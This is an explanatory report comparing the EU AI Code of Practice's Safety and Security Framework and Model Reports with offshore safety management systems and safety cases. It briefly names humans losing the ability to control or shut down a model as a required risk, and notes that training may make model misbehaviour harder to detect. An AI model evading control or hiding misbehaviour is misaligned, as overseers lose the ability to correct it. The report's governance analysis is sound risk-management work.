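# The EU AI Code's Framework and Model Reports compared with safety management systems and safety cases

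## The EU Code, safety management systems and safety cases

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that AI model developers can adopt to show they comply with the European Union's AI Act. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to the most advanced models. A company that signs it (a Signatory) writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how the whole company assesses, accepts and mitigates risk. The company also writes Safety and Security Model Reports for the models it places on the EU market, explaining why the risks from each model are acceptable. It sends both the Framework and the Model Reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

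Older industries seem to make the same distinction. An oil company or train operator has a safety management system for controlling danger across all its operations. It may also have to justify the safety of a particular platform or change to the railway, in what engineers call a safety case. Offshore and rail regulators have decades of experience with both, including how they fail. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on whether the Code's Framework and Model Reports serve the same two purposes.

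### The duties in the AI Act

The Code exists because Article 55 of the AI Act, which is short and fairly general, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *Article 55*, a page in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, includes the definition of that term. A systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on a model and use it.

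The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. Their statement, at the head of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models of mid-2025, as examples. They also warn that the threshold may soon no longer single out the most advanced models, since estimates suggest that hundreds of models will cross it within a few years.

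Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they arise from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
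- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Framework and the Model Report come from the Code, as does the idea that a company should release a model only after judging its systemic risks acceptable. This list includes neither document, and the article does not set a level to which a provider must reduce a risk.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers over providers took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year between as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office, and adds that models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), the start of enforcement made Brussels the world's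 top AI regulator. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

### What signing the Code achieves

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, after about nine months of drafting in which providers, civil society and independent experts commented on successive versions. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, then confirmed that it was adequate. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls it a "voluntary tool", but a company that declines to sign must still meet every duty in Article 55 and show by some other means that it has done so.

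A company that follows the Code does not gain a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that it complies with the Act. Article 55 reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Until such a standard appears, a provider may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, which is a weaker position. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this position accurately, but some commentators have overstated the Code's legal effect. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code does offer the presumption. The Code's own objectives, in the online edition by Alexander Zacherl, recognise that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could therefore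 accept that a Signatory had followed the Code and still find that it had breached the Act.

Signatories do get a simpler relationship with their regulator. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. A non-signatory has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. The Code therefore has some influence even over companies that reject it, because it is the standard their own measures are compared with.

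The arrangement is also less fixed than a statute. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and Signatories can decide whether to sign an updated text and may withdraw at any time. According to the same FAQ, a company that had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing would not necessarily count as having broken them, and the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith.

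### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and Pleias. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, appears separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

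The number of signatories that have taken on the safety chapter is harder to establish. The chapter is optional for companies that neither develop a model with systemic risk nor intend to, and the public list has no breakdown by chapter. A small firm's signature may therefore cover only transparency and copyright. There is much less doubt that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken on the safety chapter. The drafters used their models as examples of what the chapter is for, and the Commission lists all three without a qualification like the one it attaches to xAI.

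Meta is the most notable company missing from the list of signatories. It announced before the duties took effect that it would not sign, and it was still not on the list in September 2026. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on it either. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. A year later there were 22, including xAI, and the Commission's page does not show who left or why.

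An offshore operator must write a safety case, whereas a provider of a frontier AI model can decline to write a Model Report if it satisfies the Commission in some other way.

### Safety management systems and safety cases

A safety management system (SMS) is the organisation, responsibilities, procedures and audits by which a company controls its safety risks. In a company that runs five car ferries, for example, someone ashore is responsible for safety and answers to the board. The company has rules for training crews, a maintenance schedule for engines and lifeboats, a form on which captains report near misses, and auditors who go aboard to check whether crews follow the procedures. The SMS covers the whole fleet and continues from year to year as ships join and leave it.

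Suppose the company buys a second-hand ferry and wants to run it across an exposed strait in winter. A good SMS makes it more likely that somebody will check whether the plan is sensible, but the company needs a safety case to show that the ship is safe enough for the crossing. The safety case would include stability calculations for this hull with a full car deck, the results of timed evacuation drills, records of wave heights on the route, and the reasoning that connects this evidence to the conclusion. It covers one ship in one use, so the company would have to revise it if it moved the ferry to another route or added a deck.

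Safety cases and safety management systems depend on each other. A ferry's safety case may assume that the crew closes the bow doors before leaving port, because a company procedure requires it. If the company stops enforcing the procedure, the case no longer holds, even though the ship has not changed. Conversely, a company can have excellent procedures and conscientious crews and still operate a ship with a design flaw that no routine inspection would reveal.

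The term "safety case" has two meanings, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument supported by evidence. The writer starts with a main claim, such as that a ferry is safe enough for winter crossings, divides it into narrower claims about stability, fire and evacuation, and gives evidence for each. The writer also states the argument's assumptions so that critics can challenge particular steps. A document can be a safety case in this sense even if nobody receives or approves it, and its author can choose the format.

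In law, a safety case can be a dossier whose contents a regulation prescribes. The standard example is British offshore law, which was rebuilt after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. The duty holder, meaning the operator or owner on whom the law places the duty, must send the dossier to the regulator and may not operate the installation until the regulator has accepted it. The dossier should contain a good argument that the installation is safe, but a duty holder can fill in every prescribed heading without giving a reader much reason to believe this. An engineer can also write a convincing safety argument without any regulator seeing it.

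A Model Report could therefore be a safety case in one sense but not the other. Readers can tell whether it contains an argument from what the Signatory has to write, but whether it works like the offshore dossier depends on what the regulator does after receiving it.

Either kind of safety case needs a standard for how safe is safe enough. The British standard is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a duty holder must keep reducing a risk until the cost, time and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Code leaves more to its Signatories, who write their own acceptance criteria and justify them in the Framework. CSET considers this valuable mainly because a company that commits to its criteria in advance cannot loosen them when a release date approaches.

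### Matching the documents

The question is whether the Framework serves the same function as a safety management system, and the Model Report the same function as a safety case. Few published works address this directly by comparing the Code with offshore or rail law, so much of the answer has to come from the legal texts.

At first sight, the Framework resembles a safety management system (SMS) and the Model Report resembles a safety case. CSET describes the Framework as an overarching document and the Model Report as an account of how one model complies with it. The Code's glossary defines systemic risk management as "coordinated processes and measures to direct an organisation with regard to systemic risk", which would also describe an SMS if the word "systemic" were removed. Like a safety case, the Model Report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and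 give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The Code itself does not equate its Framework with a safety management system or its Model Reports with safety cases. The final text of the Safety and Security chapter, including its appendices and glossary, contains neither phrase. Any match therefore has to be based on what the Framework and Model Reports do.

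The Framework is closer to AI companies' own safety policies than to anything in offshore law. Companies were already publishing these policies, which set out how they would test increasingly capable models and what protections they would add. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with such a policy more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, and that "Safety and Security Frameworks" is one name for these policies. The Framework might resemble an SMS because any large organisation trying to control a danger ends up assigning responsibilities and scheduling reviews, so the resemblance would not show that the drafters had offshore safety law in mind.

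The pairing is also loose in other places. An SMS is something a company does, while the Framework is a document. Much of what the ferry company would count as part of its SMS falls under the chapter's separate commitments on responsibilities, risk culture and incident reporting, so a fair comparison may have to set the whole chapter, not only the Framework, against an SMS. In addition, one Model Report may cover several models if a reader could not understand the measures for one without reference to the others.

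The older industries do not share a single arrangement that the Code could copy. In British offshore law, the safety case for an installation must show, among other things, that the duty holder's management system is adequate, so the regulator examines the system and the installation in one dossier. In rail law, the regulator certifies the train operator's safety management system, and a separate procedure covers the justification for significant changes to the railway. The regulator does not have to accept a dossier for each train before it runs.

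## What the Code puts in the Framework and what it puts in the Model Report

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the Code's safety requirements as ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. Commitment 1 covers the Framework and Commitment 7 the Model Report, but several others supply material for both. The European Commission was still offering the original July 2025 text in September 2026.

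### The assessment behind both documents

Before a Signatory places a model on the market, it must complete a full risk assessment. It identifies the systemic risks the model could create, analyses each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and repeats the steps.

Four risks are always on the list:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
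- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks. The Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

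An estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a range of numbers. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of a 1 to 10% chance that somebody misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. Campos thinks the scenarios will matter a great deal, because companies had almost never published theirs. Critics cannot easily judge whether a company's danger threshold is in the right place without knowing what kind of attack the company has in mind.

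The Framework describes this process in general terms, and each Model Report gives the results of applying it.

### What goes in the Framework

Full assessments take a lot of work, so the Code has companies run lighter tests between them, and these can be automated. Each company must state in its Framework when it will run these tests and why it chose those "trigger points". A trigger point could be a date, a stage of development, an amount of training computation, or the moment when more people gain access to the model.

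METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes a test each time the model's "effective compute" doubles. Effective compute takes account of better training methods as well as the amount of computation. The template also includes tests before new teams get access to the model and before the model gets new tools. If a light test gives a worrying result, the company has to look more closely or carry out another full assessment.

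The Framework must also contain the company's criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For the four risks above, these criteria must include systemic risk tiers, which are levels of danger the company defines mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

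In METR's example, a model reaches a cyber tier when it can solve hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and do so half the time. A company whose models had already passed that tier would have to define a higher one.

For each tier, the Framework outlines the protections the company would need. METR's template lists two for its cyber tier. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR does not recommend these particular choices, and warns that the protections may not be enough.

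The company then has to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions. The forecast gives the AI Office some warning and shows the company how long it has to prepare the next set of protections. Ships do not become more capable every few months, so a ferry operator would have little use for such a forecast in its safety management system.

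The Framework must also say whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on decisions to go ahead with a model, and if so how.

All of this must be "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the "best practice" that providers generally accept. A company therefore cannot comply just by copying its competitors. Even if the company changes nothing, its Framework can fall below the standard as the field advances.

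### Who is responsible for what

The Framework must describe how the company divides up responsibility for systemic risk. Commitment 8 names four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that the Code presumes to be good enough:

- Oversight goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to an independent body. It supervises how the company assesses and reduces risk.
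- Ownership goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research. They manage the risk itself and the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be in charge of research or products.
- Assurance goes to someone like the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the company's processes are adequate and draws on outside auditors where appropriate.

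This arrangement is mainly meant to stop the people who want to release a model from being the only ones who check it. Smaller companies can use a simpler version, in which one board member may do most of the oversight.

Commitment 8 also requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code suggests that signs of such a culture include staff saying in surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company not retaliating against employees who report risks to the authorities.

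The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these requirements in detail. It finds that companies most need clarification on the four responsibilities, and notes that the commitment reflects best practice in other safety-critical industries. This supports comparing at least this part of the Code with a safety management system.

The Code is less clear about how much of this the Framework has to cover. It requires a high-level description of the company's measures for "systemic risk assessment and mitigation". METR takes this to mean Commitments 2 to 6, which deal with assessing risks and protecting models. But the Code's glossary also counts governance measures as mitigations, including those under Commitments 8 and 9. On that definition, the Framework should at least outline how the company allocates resources, promotes a risk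 culture and handles serious incidents.

The glossary's definition seems the better guide, since the Code says its defined terms have the meanings given in the glossary. This definition also brings the Framework closer to a description of a safety management system. On METR's reading, a company could omit from its Framework much of what makes such a system work, although METR's own template covers most of it anyway.

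### Checking and changing the Framework

The company must assess its Framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that the company is no longer following it. A serious incident or a major change in how the company develops its models could be such a reason.

The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. Adequacy is whether the processes in the Framework suit the risks of the company's models now and over the next 12 months. Adherence is whether the company has followed the Framework. The company must record any failures to follow it and the reasons for them, and write a plan to correct the problem if more failures are likely.

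This second part resembles the ferry company's audits of its crews. But the AI company can carry out the assessment itself, and the Code does not require it to send the results to the AI Office. The AI Office automatically receives only the Framework and updates to it.

Each update must come with a changelog that explains what the company changed and why. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, reports that Anthropic dropped a commitment to delete model weights as a security measure. Anthropic announced that it was removing hard unilateral commitments in general, but did not mention this one.

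A changelog would make such changes easier to notice, but it would not prevent a company from relaxing its rules just before a release. Campos describes how Anthropic removed insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk, while Campos suspects that the standard had also proved harder to meet than expected. The Code requires a company to confirm its Framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, but it sets no similar waiting period for updates to the Framework. The AI Office might learn of a late change only after the release, because the company has five business days to send it.

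"Confirmed" here means that the Framework has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require.

### What goes in the Model Report

The Model Report starts with a description of the model. The company outlines how it built and trained the model, what the model can do, and how it differs from the company's other models. It describes how people use the model or are likely to use it, including to develop or test other models. The company must also explain which principles it intends the model to follow, which instructions should take priority, and which topics the model should refuse to discuss. The report must include the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's conversation begins.

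The Model Report then gives the company's reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which they would no longer hold. For example, the company might argue that a model is safe because the company can monitor everyone who uses it. That argument would fail if somebody stole the weights and ran the model elsewhere. The company also has to explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

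Most of the remaining material is evidence. The company must provide all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must also describe its "elicitation", which means getting the model to perform as well as it can, for instance by giving it better tools or additional training. Without elicitation, a test may underestimate what the model can do.

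The company must then compare the risks with protections in place to the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. A large gap would show that safety depends heavily on the protections.

For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of what went into the model and what came out. Because the samples are random, the company cannot choose only the flattering ones, but five are too few to reveal rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of test runs. The chance that at least one of five random samples shows it is

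1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. It would take 230 samples to have a 90% chance of seeing it. The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples, and for rare dangers it would have to. The company must also include any particular test runs that were important to its understanding of a risk, whether or not they turn up in the random sample.

Even with this material, models from different companies are difficult to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI, finds that providers still have considerable discretion over how they test for biological risks and report the results. They use different methods, baselines and formats. The paper adds that tests have focused mostly on the standard public version of a model, and less consistently on programmes that give trusted users special access.

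The company must describe its protections and their limits. The Code's example of a limit is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make future bad behaviour harder to detect. For security, the company must state which kinds of attacker it aims to keep out and how its measures do so. It must also attach any available reports from independent external evaluators, or explain why none took part.

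The Model Report also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and which new protections it intends to add. It includes any information the AI Office needs to understand how the model changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique or signs that the model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read.

### How the criteria connect the two documents

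Measure 4.1 is the main link between the Framework and the Model Report. The company applies the acceptance criteria from its Framework to each model and explains the result in the Model Report.

A model reaches METR's cyber tier when it solves half of a set of eight-hour hacking challenges. If a company adopted this tier in its Framework and its new model solved 35% of the challenges, the model would be below the tier. That result alone would not be enough, because the Code also requires a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model improves after the test, that the test understated the model's abilities, or that the protections fail.

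The company might therefore decide to treat any score above 40% as reaching the tier. In the Model Report, it would give the model's score of 35%, describe how hard the testers tried to raise it, and explain why a margin of ten percentage points is enough. It might also say that the justification would fail if new software for running the model pushed the score above 40%. If that happened, the company would have to reassess the model and update the Model Report.

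A company whose model reaches a tier may still be able to release it, but the company needs the protections for that tier and must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, Measure 4.2 bars the company from going ahead. The company may have to hold the model back, restrict who can use it or withdraw it from the market.

Campos reads this as stricter than some companies' own policies. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed temporary protections when the long-term ones were not ready, and Campos believes the Code would not permit this. That reading may be too strict. The Code forbids a company from going ahead while it considers a risk unacceptable, but the company makes that judgement itself. It could argue that the temporary protections are good enough, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether to accept that argument.

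A reader needs both documents to judge whether a model is safe, because a Model Report showing that the model meets every criterion is not very reassuring if the criteria in the Framework are weak. AI providers set these criteria themselves, whereas the law sets the basic standard for British offshore operators, who must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

The two documents also cover different periods. Measure 4.2 applies while the company is developing a model and when it uses the model internally, but the Model Report is due only when the company places the model on the market. During training, a company may use the criteria in its Framework to decide several times that it is safe to continue before it has to write a Model Report. If it keeps the model for its own use and never places it on the EU market, it does not have to write one.

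### When the Model Report has to change

A company must update a Model Report when it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined the report's justification. This could be a condition the company listed in advance, a serious incident involving its own model or a similar one from another company, a new way of using the model, or a better testing method that casts doubt on the earlier results.

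If the company plans to change the model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time".

The company must also give the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the company will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to one the company has already judged acceptable. Each update must contain a changelog and current information on everything in the original report.

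The Code treats different versions of a model as the same model for most purposes, so one Model Report may have to cover several versions. According to Commission guidelines that METR quotes, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first and most expensive stage of training, and anything the provider later develops from that run is still the same model. A provider may also cover different models in one report when their assessments are too closely linked to explain separately.

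### Models similar to one already judged safe

AI companies often release a large model along with smaller, cheaper ones. Appendix 2 lets them compare a new model with a "safe reference model" instead of repeating all the work for each model.

To serve as a reference for a particular risk, a model must normally have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The company must also know enough about the model and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

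The new model then qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The company does not foresee a materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker protections, that could materially increase the risk.

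Campos gives the example of a company that simultaneously trains Anthropic's large, medium and small models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku). If the company can show that Opus is safe, and it gives the other two similar protections, it can focus most of its effort on Opus. A ferry company might reason similarly about a smaller ship built to a design it already knows well.

A model that qualifies does not need independent external evaluators, six-monthly updates or a public summary of its Model Report. The company must still write a Model Report and explain in it how both models meet the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

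One notable weakness is that a model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even if nobody has assessed it by the Code's methods. The other conditions still apply, but having no reason to think a model is unsafe is a much weaker requirement than a full assessment.

### What the AI Office and the public can see

The AI Office receives both documents without redactions, except any that national security laws require in the Model Report. The company must also keep more detailed records for at least ten years after the model's release and provide them if the AI Office asks. These records include a full description of how the company built the model and ran its tests.

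Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

The public may see much less, because companies have to publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would make their protections less effective. The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the assessment results and the protections. Campos doubts that companies will publish their numerical risk estimates, because such numbers look bad, but thinks it is valuable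 for governments to have them.

### A release calendar

The dates below are for a hypothetical provider writing its first Framework. On 1 February 2027, it notifies the Commission that its new model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and it plans to release the model on 5 April.

| Date | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Notify the Commission |
| 1 March 2027 | Confirm the Framework by this date |
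| 8 March 2027 | Give the AI Office access to the Framework, if the provider confirmed it on 1 March |
| 5 April 2027 | Release the model and provide the Model Report, or an interim report |
| 26 April 2027 | Provide the full Model Report, if the provider used the extension |
| 5 October 2027 | Provide an updated Model Report, if the model is still among the provider's most capable and no exception applies |
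| 5 April 2028 | Carry out a Framework assessment by this date |

The provider must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, in this case by 1 March, and at least two weeks before the release, in this case by 22 March. Both deadlines apply, so the provider has to meet the earlier one. If it had notified the Commission on 15 March, the four weeks would have run until 12 April, and the effective deadline would have been 22 March.

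This affects how far the provider commits itself in advance. The Code suggests that testers need at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so they would have to start by early March for a release on 5 April. If the deadline is 1 March, the provider settles its criteria at about the time testing begins, whereas by 22 March it could already have seen many of the results.

The Model Report is due by the release. The provider can take up to 15 more business days, until 26 April, if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the provider's reasons for going ahead and any information about changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the detailed test results. People could therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before the AI Office has all the evidence for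 the provider's reasons.

The Code does not set a deadline for the AI Office to respond to the Framework or the Model Report, and the provider does not have to wait for a response before releasing the model.

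## How offshore regulation divides the work

Offshore companies in British waters have to wait for the regulator before they start operating, a rule that goes back to the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 men.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. He concluded that the leak had probably begun when the night shift started a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Under the platform's permit-to-work system, each shift should have learned what equipment it could not use, but workers often ignored the rules and managers were too easily satisfied that the system was working.

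The platform's design made the accident much worse. Its fire walls could not withstand an explosion, and gas pipelines connecting it to neighbouring platforms burst in the heat and fed the fire.

With better paperwork, the night shift on Piper Alpha might have known about the missing valve, but the platform would still have needed stronger walls. Cullen recommended that companies develop effective safety management systems and also write a safety case for each installation, which would need the regulator's acceptance.

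Jongebloed, Wardenier and Vrouwenvelder (1992), in an early study from Delft University of Technology, similarly write that the new approach required a company to demonstrate that it had a suitable management system and to support its conclusions about major hazards with quantitative risk assessment.

### From the 1992 regulations to the current law

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, took over offshore safety in 1991, and the first safety case regulations followed in 1992. Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* reports that operating without an approved case would be an offence after November 1995. At first, companies had to write a new case every three years. In 2005, new regulations replaced this with a single case for an installation's whole life, which the company keeps up to date.

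The EU adopted similar rules in a 2013 directive, after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and spilled 4.9 million barrels of oil. Britain implemented the directive through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). According to HSE's 2020 review, published under the same title, the industry widely acknowledged that the EU had based the directive on the British system, so Britain kept its existing rules and added what was missing. EU law therefore contained a version of this arrangement more than ten years before the Code.

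By July 2018, 320 installations had moved to the 2015 regulations, which stayed in force after Britain left the EU. HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production* explains that the regulations have also covered carbon capture and offshore hydrogen since 6 April 2026.

The duty holder is the operator of a production installation, such as a platform that extracts oil, or the owner of a non-production installation, such as a drilling rig. For oil and gas, the regulator is a partnership between HSE, which deals with safety, and a government body that deals with pollution.

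### The company's policy and management system

Regulation 7 requires a company to write a corporate major accident prevention policy. A major accident includes a fire, explosion or loss of well control that kills or seriously injures someone, or has significant potential to do so. The policy sets out the company's overall aims for controlling the risk of major accidents and explains how its directors will achieve them. It covers all the company's installations in British waters and outside the EU.

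Much of what the policy must address under Schedule 1 concerns people. The company must explain how it builds a strong safety culture, keeps staff competent and rewards the behaviour it wants. It must also say how intensively it audits its processes and explain the directors' responsibility for ensuring at all times that the policy is suitable and works as intended.

This policy was new in 2015, and HSE reports that it was harder than expected. Under the earlier offshore regulations, a company's management was examined through the safety case for each installation.

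Regulation 8 requires a company to have "a document setting out its safety and environmental management system", as an SMS is called offshore. The wording distinguishes the system from the document that describes it. The system is how the company carries out its policy, and it must fit into the company's overall management.

For example, the directors might commit in the policy to making maintenance safe on every platform. The management system would include the permit-to-work procedure, the managers responsible for it, and the auditors who check whether workers follow it.

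Schedule 3 lists the subjects the management system must address, including:

- who is responsible for what;
- how the company identifies and evaluates major hazards;
- how it controls them in normal operation and responds to emergencies;
- how it manages change;
- how it monitors performance and carries out audits and reviews.

Schedule 2 is more specific about some of the aims. The company must plan so that the failure of one containment barrier cannot by itself cause a major accident, and it must guard against people manipulating safety data. It must also give attention to rewarding staff who report near misses and to protecting whistleblowers.

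### The safety case for each installation

Each safety case covers one installation in one place. For a production platform, Schedule 6 lists 24 items the safety case must include, from the operator's address to the properties of the seabed. The operator must say how many people will be on board, describe the structure, wells and pipelines, and give the limits within which the platform can operate safely. The safety case must list the activities the platform is capable of as well as those it will carry out. It must also explain where people would shelter from a fire, how they would escape, and how the control systems would keep working if everyone left.

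These details do not amount to a justification by themselves, so regulation 16 requires the duty holder to demonstrate that:

- its management system is adequate to ensure that it complies with safety law and manages its contractors satisfactorily;
- it has adequate arrangements for audits and audit reports;
- it has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident;
- it has evaluated the risks and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them.

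The first two are about how the company manages safety. The other two are about what could go wrong on the installation and what the company has done about it.

HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006 and still on HSE's list of guidance, explains what a good demonstration looks like. The safety case should present its main arguments clearly, with enough detail to make them convincing. It has to be self-contained, so a company cannot merely refer to another document for an essential part of the argument. The company should consider a range of further safety measures, analyse the benefit of each, and explain which are reasonably practicable. It should also explain how it has taken uncertainty into account. A document that meets these principles is a safety case in the engineering sense as well as the legal one.

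The rules no longer specifically require quantitative risk assessment. Since 2005, they have also not required the safety case to demonstrate separately that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Instead, the duty holder demonstrates compliance with safety law as a whole. HSE says the change did not lower the standard, because reducing risk so far as is reasonably practicable is a key requirement of that law.

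### How the company's documents enter the safety case

The safety case for a production platform must contain a copy of the corporate policy and an adequate description of the management system, including any parts relevant to that platform. The duty holder must also demonstrate that the system is adequate. A company with six platforms, each with its own safety case, would therefore include the same policy in all six and explain in each how its management system works on that platform.

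The regulations contain no procedure for accepting the policy or the management system separately. The regulator judges them when it assesses an installation, and could in principle find a system adequate for a small uncrewed platform but not for a large one with 200 people on board.

The document describing the management system must in turn include the company's arrangements for preparing safety cases and submitting them to the regulator. Poor safety cases may therefore be evidence of a problem with the company's management system.

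Suppose a safety case relies on an emergency gas valve that closes quickly enough only if technicians test it every month. If the company saves money by testing the valves on all its platforms every six months instead, it may undermine several safety cases at once.

A sale can have a similar effect. The regulations treat a new duty holder as having done whatever the previous one did to comply, so the platform's accepted safety case continues to apply. But that safety case describes the seller's management system. A buyer that handled maintenance and emergencies differently would probably have to revise the safety case, even if the platform itself had not changed.

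### Getting a safety case accepted

The regulator becomes involved before a production platform is built. The operator sends a design notification early enough that it can use any comments the regulator makes within the next three months. The regulator must comment or state that it has no comments. It does not formally accept the design, but the safety case must later describe how far the operator took the comments into account.

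The 2015 regulations set different notice periods for different activities, although the regulator can agree to shorter ones:

| Activity | What the company sends | Minimum notice | Regulator's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to operate a production platform | Safety case | 6 months | Must accept it first |
| Moving a drilling rig in British waters to begin operating there | Safety case | 3 months | Must accept it first |
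| Making a material change to an accepted case | Revised safety case | 3 months, or 6 weeks if it relates to a combined operation | Must accept it first |
| Dismantling a fixed platform | Revised safety case | 3 months | Must accept it first |
| Working on a well | Notification | 21 days, or 10 for some work without drilling | Can stop the work by objecting |
| Combining operations with another installation | Notification | 21 days | Can stop the work by objecting |

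A company has to wait for the regulator to assess its safety case, even if the assessment takes too long. When only a notification is required, the company can go ahead once the notice period ends if the regulator has not responded.

HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) shows how the assessment works. During the first 15 days, the regulator does an initial review and can return a case that is unlikely to be accepted. Specialists then read the parts in their fields and raise issues, and the duty holder must respond formally. An assessment manager combines the specialists' findings into a recommendation, and a designated decision maker accepts or rejects the case. The regulator aims to decide by day 180 for a new production platform and by day 90 for a rig or a material change.

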